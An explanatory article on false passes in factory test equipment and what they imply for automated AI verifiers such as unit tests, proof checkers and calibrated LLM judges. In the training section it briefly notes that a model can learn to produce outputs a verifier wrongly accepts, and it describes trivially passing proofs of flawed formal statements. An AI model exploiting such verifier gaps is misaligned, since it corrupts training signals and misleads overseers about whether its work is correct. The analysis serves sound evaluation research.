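# False passes in automated test equipment and what they teach about automated AI verifiers

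## What is a false pass, and which error rate is meant?

A false pass is a bad item that a test accepts. The term comes from manufacturing, where a machine measures units before they ship. No machine measures perfectly, so manufacturers ship a few defective units and scrap a few sound ones. Engineers and statisticians have been calculating how often each mistake happens since the 1950s. The same calculations now apply in AI development, where software checks whether a model's program works, its answer to a mathematics problem is right, or its essay meets a list of criteria. A bad output that passes can end up in a product, count towards a benchmark score or be used to train the next model.

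Factories check electronics with automated test equipment (ATE). The National Bureau of Standards report *Economic Model of Calibration Improvements for Automatic Test Equipment* (1984), by Stephen Weber and Anne Hillstrom, uses the term for electronic gear, controlled by a microprocessor or programmable computer, that tests components, circuit boards, wiring harnesses or whole assemblies at high speed. The AI counterpart is a verifier, which is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an AI output.

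Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that trains a model by rewarding the outputs a verifier accepts. They sort verifiers by what happens to the response:

- An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer.
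- An execution-based checker runs the response. It may run a program against unit tests, which feed the code chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, or run a formal proof through a proof checker such as Lean.
- A model-based verifier is itself a language model, prompted or trained to say whether an output is correct or good. The usual name is LLM judge.

### What counts as good

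An error rate is meaningful only once we have defined a good item. For a measured property, the definition is a specification limit or a pair of limits. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology (measurement in trade and regulation), counts an item as conforming if its true value lies inside the limits, whatever the instrument reads. Nobody can observe the true value directly, so to find out how many accepted items were bad, a factory has to measure them again with a much more accurate instrument and use its result as the reference verdict.

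A program is good if it behaves as intended on every input it might meet, and a unit-test suite contains only a handful of those inputs. A much larger suite can supply the reference verdict, although it is also finite. A solution to a mathematics problem usually counts as good if its final answer is correct, but other definitions are possible. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also require sound reasoning, so they count a correct answer that rests on a logical or arithmetical error as a false positive. By their standard, a checker that compares final answers flawlessly still passes bad solutions.

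Whether a proof checker has false passes depends on how "good" is defined. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers with no false passes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found many formal statements that do not match the original problem. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but its formal version omits the equality cases. Another formal version had contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows, so a trivial proof passed. Such proofs are correct passes if "good" means "proves the formal statement", but false passes if it means "solves the intended problem". The oracle claim holds only under the first definition, and someone who wants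 a problem solved generally means the second.

### Four outcomes and three rates

With good and bad settled, every test has four possible outcomes. OIML's guide gives a worked case. A machine makes resistors that must lie between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, and about 90% of them do. A fast ohmmeter then checks each one, with pass limits slightly tighter than the specification. Out of an average 100 resistors:

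| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 83 | 7 (false fails) | 90 |
| Bad | 1 (false pass) | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

There is one false pass in the table, and three defensible ways to turn it into a rate. They differ only in the denominator. (The vertical bar below reads "given that the item is".)

- The false-pass rate, β = P(pass | bad), is the share of bad items that pass. Here it is 1 in 10, or 10%.
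- The escape rate, E = P(bad | pass), is the share of passed items that are bad. Here it is 1 in 84, about 1.2%.
- The joint false-accept probability, P(bad and pass), is the share of all tested items that are both bad and passed. Here it is 1 in 100, or 1%.

People use "false-pass rate", "false-accept rate" and "false-positive rate" loosely for all three. For these resistors the loose usage covers a factor of ten.

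Converting between them takes two more quantities. The yield Y is the share of items that are good before testing (for an AI model, its true success rate), and the sensitivity s is the share of good items that pass. A share Ys of all items is good and passes. A share (1−Y)β is bad and passes, which is the joint probability. The escape rate is the second share divided by everything that passes:

E = (1−Y)β / [Ys + (1−Y)β]

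### The same tester with worse input

Suppose a tester passes 95% of good items and 2% of bad ones (s = 0.95, β = 0.02), and it tests 10,000 items from each of two sources.

| | Y = 0.9 | Y = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good items that pass | 8,550 | 2,850 |
| Bad items that pass | 20 | 140 |
| False-pass rate β | 2% | 2% |
| Joint probability | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Escape rate E | 0.23% | 4.7% |

The tester is the same in both columns and only the incoming quality differs, so a customer of the second source receives about twenty times as many bad items per thousand.

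The reason is that the ratio of bad to good items among those passed is [(1−Y)/Y] × (β/s), where the first factor depends on whatever produces the items and the second on the tester. Lowering the yield from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the first factor by 21. To bring the escape rate back down to 0.23%, the tester's β would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Whatever the tester's quality, there are no false passes if every incoming item is good, and every pass is false if every item is bad. NASA's handbook on measurement decision risk concludes that in many if not most cases the quality of the items before testing affects the risk more than any other variable.

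Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-written code. They had models of varying strength write programs for two sets of short coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and checked its verdicts against extended suites with many more test cases. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that was wrong rose steadily as the model got weaker. A lower Y would produce this even with β unchanged, but Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write fragile programs whose errors the original tests happen to miss, which would raise β. In either case, if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passed attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by trying again until something passes.

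Incoming quality can also fall during a single run. When a model generates programs until one passes, it gets a pass on the easy problems within a few attempts. On most of the remaining problems, nearly all its programs are wrong, so late passes are more often false than early ones.

### Who quotes which rate

Calibration laboratories, which check measuring instruments against better ones, mostly quote the joint probability. NASA's handbook calls it "unconditional" false-accept risk and reports that articles and software in the field mean this rate by default. It describes this as odd, since a consumer receives only items that passed. Its explanation is that the conditional version appeared only in the late 1970s, after practitioners had grown used to the unconditional one. OIML's guide defines global consumer's risk as the "probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted". Most readers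 would take that to mean β, which is 10% for the resistors, but the guide's formula computes the joint probability, which is 1%.

The joint probability is close to the escape rate when nearly everything passes, as often happens in a calibration laboratory. But it can make a weak test look good, because it can never exceed 1−Y. If 99% of a laboratory's incoming instruments are good, its joint rate is only 1% even if it passes every instrument without measuring it. That rate would be well under the 2% limit in the American calibration standard Z540.3, as quoted by Fluke Calibration, if the clause has the field's default meaning.

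Chip makers call the escape rate the defect level and quote it in defective parts per million (DPM). Tahoori (2010), in *Testing Digital Systems I*, says that a typical claim is under 200 DPM, or 0.02%, and that yields usually range from 10% to 90%. By the odds formula, a test with the same β and s would pass 81 times as many bad chips per good chip at 10% yield as at 90%. These claims can also be wrong. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), written by operators of a large computing fleet, puts the real figure at around 5,000 DPM over a chip's lifetime, compared with the 100 to 500 DPM or less that the industry expects. The 5,000 includes chips that fail early in service as well as those already defective on delivery.

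In machine learning the standard term is "false-positive rate", which in textbooks means β. Gupta and Joshi define it that way, as the probability that the verifier rewards a response given that the response is incorrect. But Wang and colleagues divide false positives by the number of answers that the automatic check marked correct, so their "false positive rate" is an escape rate. Their figures therefore depend on how often the model is right and are not comparable to a β from another paper.

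The useful rate depends on the question. β comes closest to describing the verifier alone, E indicates how far a user can trust a pass, and the joint probability multiplied by the batch size gives the expected number of bad passes.

### Who pays for each mistake

Metrologists call the probability of a false pass "consumer's risk" and the probability of a false fail "producer's risk", after the party that usually bears the cost. The names do not always match who pays. Weber and Hillstrom, in the National Bureau of Standards model, point out that the producer pays for most false passes under warranty, and that an organisation testing its own equipment for maintenance pays for both kinds of error.

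A false pass usually costs more than a false fail, which may mean a needless retest or a good component scrapped. After a false pass, a whole system can break down in the field and need diagnosis and repair on site, and sometimes there is an accident. Assembly makes this worse because one bad part can ruin the assembly it goes into. On a board with N parts, each defective with probability q, the chance of at least one defect is 1 − (1−q)^N. Tahoori calculates that with 200 parts at 1,000 DPM, 18% of boards contain a bad part, and at 10,000 DPM, 87% do.

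False fails also do harm. Of the 16 resistors that the ohmmeter rejected, 7 were good. In some settings, a false fail is worse than a false pass. In another of OIML's examples, police who want to be almost certain before they write a speeding ticket let some speeders go to avoid fining a lawful driver.

A false fail on an AI output often does little harm, because the model can try again. Stroebl and colleagues assigned each correct program that passes a value of 1 and each false pass a value of −c. Accepting a passed program then has a positive expected value only if the escape rate E is below 1/(1+c). At c = 4, E must be below 20%, and for all four models they plotted, the best policy was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free.

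The same asymmetry appears in training, at least in one set of code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi review. With the two error rates adding up to the same total, a model scored 16.0 when the training errors were mostly false fails and 14.6 when they were mostly false passes, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The gap between the first two scores is modest, and these errors were random. A more serious problem is that a model can also learn to produce the particular outputs that a verifier wrongly accepts.

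### Two ways for a bad item to pass

The first source of false passes is measurement error near a limit. The ohmmeter in the resistor example has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and an upper pass limit of 1,500.18 ohms. A resistor whose true value is 1,500.21 ohms, just out of specification, will read low enough to pass about 23% of the time. One at 1,500.30 ohms will pass about once in 700 tries. β is an average over the bad items a process makes, so it is higher on the same instrument when more of those items are just out of specification. The two-source example simplified this by holding β fixed while Y changed.

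The second source of false passes is a fault that the test does not check for. In one HumanEval task, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list. Its solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. No reading was close to any limit, and rerunning the same tests would have given the same result every time. Chip engineers track this problem through fault coverage, the share of possible faults on a list that a test would detect. The National Bureau of Standards model does not cover such faults because it deals only with continuous measurements subject to error.

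An LLM judge can fail in both ways. It may misjudge an essay against a sound list of criteria, or it may faithfully apply a list that omits something important. Gupta and Joshi insist on distinguishing these failures because a more accurate judge corrects only the first.

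## How far inside the specification should the pass limit sit?

Measurement error can cause a bad part to pass. A factory can reduce these false passes by making the test stricter than the specification. For example, if a part may measure up to 10 units, the test might pass only readings up to 9. The distance between the two limits is called the guard band. A wider guard band stops more bad parts but also rejects more good ones.

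### True value plus error

The National Bureau of Standards report traces the model behind this decision to three papers from the 1950s. In 1954 Alan Eagle defined the two risks and plotted how they change with the test limits. In the same journal issue, Frank Grubbs and Helen Coon worked out how to choose the limits. In 1959 D. B. Owen and J. M. Wiesen extended the calculation to one-sided and asymmetric limits. Weber and Hillstrom then modified the model to account for undetected bias in the test equipment.

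The model treats each reading as the sum of two independent parts:

measured value = true value + error

True values are normally distributed around the process average. Measurement errors are also normally distributed. Their standard deviation, σ, measures the random error, and their average is the bias, which is zero for an instrument that reads correctly on average.

An item whose true value t lies above the upper specification limit passes if its measurement error is negative enough to bring the reading under the pass limit A. With no bias, the probability of this is Φ((A − t)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The joint false-accept probability is the sum, over all bad values of t, of this probability multiplied by how often the process makes items with that true value.

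If the process is centred, items further outside the specification are both rarer and less likely to pass, so most false passes come from items just outside a limit. With a specification of ±10, a measurement error with standard deviation 2, 95% of items good and no guard band, about 90% of false passes have true values within 2 units of a limit.

Weber and Hillstrom worked through the case of a resistor for a calculator. The resistors average 100 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the specification runs from 99.2 to 100.8, so about 4.6% are bad. The tester reads 0.1 ohm too high on average, its random error is also 0.1 ohm, and the engineers have set a guard band of 0.1 ohm at each end. Out of 10,000 resistors:

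| Change | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 580 |
| Remove the bias | 18 | 460 |
| Cut the random error to 0.04 ohm | 19 | 475 |
| Halve the guard band | 70 | 385 |
| Remove the bias and halve the guard band | 41 | 276 |
| Remove the bias, cut the random error to 0.04 ohm and the guard band to 0.02 ohm | 19 | 88 |

Moving the limit reduces either false passes or false failures but increases the other. A better instrument reduces both, and the factory can then use part of the gain to narrow the guard band.

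The tester reads 0.1 ohm high, and this bias cancels the guard band at the lower limit and doubles it at the upper one. As a result, bad resistors pass near the lower limit and good ones fail near the upper limit. The bias has this effect only because nobody has noticed it. Engineers who knew its size could shift the limits to match.

Reducing random error without correcting bias can increase false passes if the bias shifts readings toward passing by more than the guard band. The more precise instrument then passes nearly every out-of-specification item whose shifted reading falls inside the pass limit, whereas a noisier instrument would reject some of them.

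### What the two mistakes cost

Grubbs and Coon chose the limit that minimises the expected cost per item, which is the cost of each kind of mistake times its joint probability. Their equation looks complicated, but it has a simple meaning. A small shift of the limit changes the verdict only on items that read almost exactly at the limit. At the best limit, accepting such an item must therefore cost as much on average as rejecting it. If a false pass costs c times as much as a false fail, this happens when

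P(bad | reading is exactly at the limit) = 1/(1+c)

Stroebl and colleagues' rule for accepting AI-written code has the same right-hand side as Grubbs and Coon's rule, but they applied it to the whole batch of passed programs rather than to the marginal item.

For the resistors above, with the bias removed, the equation gives these guard bands:

| Cost of a false pass ÷ cost of a false fail | Best guard band (ohms) |
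|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 |
| 2.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

The negative value in the first row means that the pass limit should sit outside the specification. Most resistors are close to 100 ohms, so one that reads exactly 100.8 is more likely to be a good resistor with a positive error than a bad one with a negative error. Its most probable true value is about 100.75. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is better to accept the resistor than to reject it.

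Rough cost estimates also seem good enough, because raising the cost ratio from 10 to 100 in the table moves the best limit by only 0.1 ohm, one standard deviation of the tester's error. The spread of production matters too, because when a process makes more items near the limit, an item with a borderline reading is more likely to be bad.

### The test uncertainty ratio and the 2% rule

Calibration laboratories often use a simpler quantity, the test uncertainty ratio (TUR). It is the specification limit divided by the measurement uncertainty at 95% confidence, which is about two standard deviations (Delker, 2021, *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance*, Sandia National Laboratories). With a specification of ±10 and an uncertainty of ±4, the TUR is 2.5.

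Delker takes the 2% limit in the calibration standard ANSI/NCSL Z540.3 to mean the joint probability. In *A guardbanding method for managing false accept risk under process bias*, Delker and Peguero (2022) write that laboratories usually comply by either using an instrument with a TUR above 4 or adding a suitable guard band. A TUR above 4 keeps the joint probability under 2% as long as more than 80% of the items are in tolerance.

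The 2% is an average over many items, and the risk for a single item can be much higher. OIML's guide therefore distinguishes global risk, which is the joint probability, from "specific" risk, which is the probability that an accepted item is bad, given its measured value. If the pass limit equals the specification limit and we know only the measurement, an item measured exactly at the limit has a specific risk of 50%, however low the global risk is.

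### Five pass limits for one specification

Most guard-band formulas multiply the specification limit by a factor that depends on the TUR, written R below. The last two columns of the table show shares of all items tested, calculated from the model above for the ±10 case with 95% of items in tolerance.

| Method | Factor | Pass limit | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 1 | ±10 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
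| Root-sum-square | √(1 − 1/R²) | ±9.17 | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Dobbert | 1 − M/R | ±9.14 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| NCSLI RP-10 | 1.25 − 1/R | ±8.5 | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Subtract the full uncertainty | 1 − 1/R | ±6.0 | 0.03% | 22% |

Michael Dobbert's method uses M = 1.04 − exp(0.38 ln R − 0.54), which he fitted numerically to keep the joint probability at or below 2% whatever share of the items is in tolerance. The formula should not be used above a TUR of 4, because it can then put the pass limit outside the specification.

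Delker compared the methods across a range of TURs, with 95% of items in tolerance. The root-sum-square method held false passes to about 0.6% for TURs below 4, but its false fails rose from 2% at a TUR of 4 to 18% at a TUR of 1.5. Dobbert's method gave similar results. When Delker varied the share of items in tolerance, false fails from subtracting the full uncertainty reached as high as 50% at a TUR of 1.5. RP-10 could exceed 2% false passes even at a TUR of 4, where its factor is exactly 1 and there is no guard band. Delker recommends either root-sum-square or Dobbert's method, except for a one-sided limit where nothing is known about the items, because full subtraction is then the only option.

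Full subtraction limits the specific risk, though it looks wasteful by these figures. An item that reads 6.0 is two standard deviations inside the specification, so even if we know nothing about the production process, the chance that it is bad is only 2.3%. Items that read closer to the centre are safer. An item that reads 9.17, which root-sum-square would just accept, has a 34% chance of being bad on the measurement alone, or about 13% if we also know that 95% of items are good. A laboratory that certifies thousands of instruments may care about the average risk, but the buyer of a single critical part would probably prefer the stricter limit.

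Every row of the table complies with the 2% rule, but the false-pass rate (β) falls from about 24% with no guard band to 14% with root-sum-square and 0.6% with full subtraction.

### Noisy testers and lost yield

Chip makers usually start from a target escape rate and set the limit to meet it. In *Retesting Schemes That Improve Test Quality and Yield Using a Test Guardband*, Yeh and Chen (2023) calculated how much yield this loses as the tester gets noisier. In their example, the chips have a timing limit of 1,165 picoseconds, 95% of them meet it, and the escape rate must stay at 300 DPM.

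| Standard deviation of tester error (ps) | Guard band (ps) | Share of chips that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 93.2% |
| 30 | 59 | 84.6% |
| 50 | 109 | 69.3% |
| 70 | 167 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 271 | 22.7% |

Customers receive the same quality in every row, but with the noisiest tester the factory throws away roughly three-quarters of its good chips. The figures fit chips averaging 1,000 picoseconds with a standard deviation of 100, so in the last row the tester's error is as large as the differences between the chips. There the pass limit has moved to 894 picoseconds, so the average chip fails.

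Faster chips can also lower the share that passes if the tester's accuracy doesn't improve. In a second calculation, Yeh and Chen kept accuracy fixed while chip speeds rose from 3.0 to 4.4 gigahertz. The share that passed fell from 71% to 55% with a target of 300 DPM, and from 59% to under 38% with a target of 10 DPM. They propose retest schemes to recover some of the loss.

### Where guard bands fail

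The simple formulas assume that production is centred between the limits, but Delker and Peguero report that real processes are often off-centre. When the shift was up to about 50% of the distance from the centre to a limit, the usual guard bands still kept the joint probability under 2%. At 75%, neither the usual guard bands nor a TUR above 4 kept it under 2%.

Their replacement factor is 1 − 1.1/(5R − 3), which puts the pass limit at about ±8.84 in the ±10 case. It holds the joint probability to 2% for shifts up to 1 − 1/R, which is 60% at a TUR of 2.5. They let the allowed shift vary with R because a guard band wide enough for every large shift would reject too many good items. They also argue that a large shift would be obvious with a poor instrument because so many items would fail.

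The formulas also assume normal distributions, which would be a mistake in one example from OIML's guide. Ball bearings must wobble by less than 2 micrometres. They average 1 micrometre with a standard deviation of 0.5, but wobble cannot be negative, so the distribution has a long upper tail and 4.2% of the bearings are bad. A normal curve with the same average and spread would put only 2.3% above the limit. The guide instead fits a skewed curve and integrates numerically. A pass limit of 1.7 micrometres then keeps the joint probability to 0.1%, but it also rejects good bearings that make up 7.5% of production. So a factory can set a pass limit for an unusual distribution, but it has to measure the distribution first.

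A better curve does not help catch defects that are far from the limit. Tightening a limit changes the verdict only on items whose readings fall between the old limit and the new one. A chip with perfect timing and a broken memory cell reads in the middle of the timing range, so it passes the timing test at any sensible guard band. Large misreadings are also almost impossible under the normal model. In the ±10 case, an item with a true value of 20 would read below 9.17 about three times in a hundred million. If a factory finds that such items do pass, the cause is something other than ordinary measurement error, such as a loose contact or a test that never ran.

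### Which AI verifiers have a margin?

The National Bureau of Standards model needs a continuous measurement, which is very restrictive for AI verifiers. Weber and Hillstrom did not think this requirement very restrictive for chips, because even digital chips require some analogue measurements.

A unit-test suite normally accepts a program only if it passes every test, so the pass limit is already as strict as it can be. The faulty HumanEval program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed every test. To make the suite stricter, someone has to write new tests. The pass limit can't be tightened for an exact-match answer checker or a proof checker either.

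A few tests are small exceptions because they do measure something. If a program must finish within 2 seconds and its running time varies by about a tenth of a second between runs, a pass limit of 1.8 seconds leaves an ordinary guard band. A tolerance on a numerical answer could work the same way.

An LLM judge is a better candidate for a guard band because it can produce a score, such as the probability it assigns to the verdict "correct". A developer can then require a score of 0.95 for a pass instead of 0.5. The developer can also have the judge abstain on intermediate scores and let a person or a second check decide those cases. This amounts to two guard bands, one against false passes and one against false fails.

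A judge's score of 0.95 is hard to interpret because it comes without a stated uncertainty. An ohmmeter's uncertainty is given in ohms and comes from calibration against better instruments. To set a threshold for the judge, the developer has to collect outputs with reference verdicts and measure how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence.

### Calibrating a judge's threshold

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, did this for judges that choose the better of two responses. The reference verdicts are human preferences. The user picks α, the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts that the judge does give, and the method then works as follows:

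1. Show the judge each labelled pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and average the probability it gives to the same response.
2. Turn the average into an uncertainty score (its entropy), which is zero when the judge is certain and highest at 50%.
3. For each possible cut-off, take the labelled pairs with uncertainty at or below it. Count the verdicts, k, and the errors among them, w.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which (w + 1)/k ≤ α.
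5. On new pairs, accept the judge's verdict if its uncertainty is at or below the cut-off, and otherwise abstain. If no cut-off qualified, abstain on everything.

Step 4 adds the extra 1 in case the next, unlabelled verdict is an error. At α = 10%, a cut-off that accepts 100 labelled verdicts qualifies if at most 9 of them are errors.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of three sets of human preferences. They used half of each set for calibration and half for testing, over 1,000 random splits. At α = 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs when it had to answer every one.

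SCOPE's guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could still produce a cut-off that is too loose. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), gives a stronger kind of guarantee. It replaces the extra 1 with a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on a proportion estimated from a sample. With 95% confidence, the error rate at a given threshold is then below the bound. This requires more labels. If the judge makes no errors on the labelled items, a limit of 5% requires 59 accepted verdicts, compared with 20 under SCOPE's rule.

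The judges in this second paper decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct, which is closer to what a verifier does. If a judge's first attempt is too uncertain, the judge gets the top three web search results and tries again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt.

Two details weaken the guarantee in practice. First, the proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure searches many pairs and keeps the one that decides the most items. Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search. Second, the reference verdicts in their main results came from another language model, which compared each answer with a known correct one. The error rates in those results therefore measure disagreement with that model and do not account for its mistakes.

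### Errors among all verdicts, or only among passes?

Both methods limit the errors among all accepted verdicts. For a judge of correctness, those errors include both false passes and false fails, so a user who sees only the passed outputs gets much weaker protection than α suggests.

Suppose a judge passes 200 outputs and fails 800, and α is 10%. The guarantee allows 100 errors among these 1,000 verdicts. If all of them are false passes, half of the passed outputs are bad. In general, the escape rate can be as high as α divided by the share of verdicts that are passes. The problem is worst when the model being judged is weak and passes are rare.

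The same rule limits the escape rate directly if, during calibration, k counts only the labelled outputs that the judge passed and w counts only the bad ones among them. This requires more labelling, because outputs that the judge failed no longer count towards k.

The guarantee would still depend on exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled items and the new ones must come from the same source. A change in the model being judged can break this assumption. In the earlier example of two sources and one tester, a fall in the true success rate from 90% to 30% raised the escape rate twentyfold. A threshold calibrated on a strong model's answers could fail in the same way on a weak model's answers, even if the judge has not changed. Dobbert's formula can cover every in-tolerance share because it assumes a known error distribution, but nobody has one for a judge.

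Badshah and colleagues tested one kind of change by repeating the web searches about three months later, when many of the results were different, and keeping the old thresholds. The error rate stayed below the target at every level of α. But the questions and answers were the same, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when those change.

### How much does the judge leave undecided?

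A strict error limit leaves most items without a verdict, much as a noisy tester rejects most of the good chips. At α = 5%, the best result that Badshah and colleagues obtained for any combination of judge, question set and answering model was a verdict on 21% of the answers. Looser limits gave the following shares for the best of the four judges:

| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers, α = 10% | Qwen3-8B's answers, α = 20% | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, α = 10% | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, α = 20% |
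|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 20% | 83% | 10% | 51% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 7% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 86% | 11% | 53% |

The larger model's answers were harder to judge. On PopQA, at the 10% limit, the best judge decided 89% of the smaller model's answers but only 7% of the larger model's.

With the web search, one judge could decide 82% of Qwen3-8B's answers on Natural Questions at α = 20%, up from 7% without it. But the search also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of items. All four judges were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably decide many more answers at the same error limit.

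Even so, these limits are very loose by factory standards. An error rate of 5% is 50,000 per million, while the limit for Yeh and Chen's chips was 300. Certifying a judge at 300 per million under SCOPE's rule would require at least 3,334 accepted verdicts on labelled items, with no errors.

### Confident and wrong

All of this works well only if the judge makes fewer errors when it is more confident. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when a judge has to pick the best of many responses. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. A score of 0 means the stricter threshold never lowered agreement, and about 0.5 means confidence is no better than a random ordering. For Llama-3-8B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the score rose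 from 0.24 with 5 candidates to 0.46 with 20. For GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger judge, it rose from 0.12 to 0.33.

Li and colleagues largely repaired this by splitting the decision into two steps. The judge first makes a shortlist that contains the response people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. It then picks one response from the shortlist or abstains, with an error rate of at most ε when the preferred response is on the list. The scores for both steps stayed at or below 0.08. If α and ε are both 10%, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist contains the preferred response at least as often when the judge is confident as it does overall, which Li and colleagues checked on data but did not prove.

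A judge can also be certain and wrong about a single answer, for instance because it shares a misconception with the model that wrote it. Suppose 6% of a judge's most confident verdicts are errors of this sort, and its less confident verdicts are wrong more often. At α = 10%, the calibration accepts these errors. At α = 5%, no cut-off qualifies and the judge abstains on everything. No setting in between keeps the good verdicts and drops the bad ones, because the judge's score does not distinguish them. Similarly, no guard band can catch the broken memory cell in the timing test.

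SCOPE shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, which removes some confident errors. If a judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the method treats the verdict as highly uncertain. But this works only for biases that depend on the order. A judge that favours long answers will favour the same answer both times and remain confident.

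Labelled examples reveal such errors if they include enough of them. But if new outputs contain a kind of mistake absent from the labelled set, and the judge is confident those outputs are correct, they will pass even at a very strict threshold.

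## How many defects escape because the test never looks for them?

A guard band has no effect on a fault that the test doesn't check for. To estimate how many bad chips escape this way, chip makers list the possible faults, calculate what share of them the test would detect, and convert that share into an escape rate. The conversion formula dates from 1981 and takes only a few lines to derive, but the method's weak point is the list of faults it starts from.

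### Lists of possible faults

A large chip has billions of transistors, and a defect such as a broken wire can occur anywhere among them. Engineers cannot simulate every physical defect, so they use fault models, which are simplified descriptions of what a defect does to the chip's signals. Four common ones are:

- Stuck-at: a signal is permanently 0 or permanently 1.
- Transition: a signal reaches the right value but rises from 0 to 1, or falls from 1 to 0, too slowly.
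- Bridging: two wires touch, so the signal on one affects the other.
- Cell-internal (or "cell-aware"): there is a break or short inside a logic gate or another standard building block.

Each model produces a list of faults. The stuck-at list, for example, has two entries for every signal.

To calculate coverage, a simulator applies the test's input patterns to a correct copy of the circuit and to a copy with one fault from the list. If any output differs, the test detects that fault. The simulator repeats this for every fault on the list, and the fault coverage T is the share of faults the test detects.

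An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, has three signals and therefore six stuck-at faults. The input pattern 11 should give a 1, so it detects a stuck-at-0 fault on either input or on the output. The pattern 01 should give a 0, so it detects the first input stuck at 1 and the output stuck at 1. Together, these two patterns detect five of the six faults, for a coverage of 83%. Adding the pattern 10 detects the second input stuck at 1 and brings coverage to 100%.

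With the patterns in that order, the correct output is 1, 0, 0. It never has to rise after the first pattern, so a gate that switches too slowly from 0 to 1 would pass. The test misses this transition fault in a single-gate circuit even though it has full stuck-at coverage.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* ranks fault models by the simulation effort and number of patterns they need. Stuck-at models need the least, followed by transition fault models, and cell-aware models are among those that need the most.

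### From coverage to escape rate

T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown derived the standard formula. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each occurring independently with probability p.

1. A chip is good if it has none of the n faults, so the yield is Y = (1−p)^n.
2. The test detects m of the faults, so T = m/n. A chip passes if it has none of those m.
3. A chip that passes may still have any of the other n−m faults. The probability that it has none of them is (1−p)^(n−m), which equals Y^(1−T).

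The escape rate is therefore

E = 1 − Y^(1−T)

| Fault coverage T | Escapes at Y = 0.9 (DPM) | Escapes at Y = 0.5 (DPM) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,481 | 66,967 |
| 95% | 5,254 | 34,064 |
| 99% | 1,053 | 6,908 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |

To reach the 200 DPM that chip makers typically claim, a factory needs about 99.8% coverage at a yield of 90%, and about 99.97% at a yield of 50%. When escapes are rare, the formula is close to E = (1−T) × (−ln Y), where 1−T is the share of faults the test cannot detect and −ln Y is roughly the average number of faults per chip.

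Under this model, the false-pass rate β is slightly lower than 1−T, because a bad chip may have two or more faults and the test needs to detect only one of them. Bad chips are more likely to have multiple faults when the yield is low, so β falls as yield falls. At 99% coverage, β is 0.95% for a yield of 90% and 0.70% for a yield of 50%.

The derivation assumes that faults are independent and equally likely, that the test always catches a fault it covers, and that it never rejects a good chip. *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage in the Presence of an Unreliable BIST* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) reports that other researchers have shown the formula still holds if the calculation gives more weight to likelier faults. The most important assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that every real defect behaves like one of the n faults on the list.

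### Clusters, overlaps and faulty testers

Tahoori compares the formula with results for the Motorola 6802, an early microprocessor. About 12,000 of 18,500 chips passed a test with 99.9% stuck-at coverage. The formula predicts that a test with 96.6% coverage would have passed 174 bad chips (14,454 DPM). The actual number was 103 (8,471 DPM).

One explanation is that defects cluster on the silicon wafer. The same number of defects then ruins fewer chips, but each bad chip has more faults and is easier to catch. If bad chips have k faults on average, a corrected formula is

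E = x / (Y + x), where x = (1−T)(1−Y)e^(−(k−1)T)

This predicts 217 escapes for k = 1 and 84 for k = 2. A k of about 1.8 would match the observed 103, but fitting k to the result afterwards barely tests the prediction. The comparison also leaves out any defect that the 99.9% test missed, because "bad" here means that a chip failed that test.

Another version uses the average number of faults per chip, λ, and a clustering parameter, κ, which is smaller when clustering is stronger:

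E = 1 − [(κ + Tλ) / (κ + λ)]^κ

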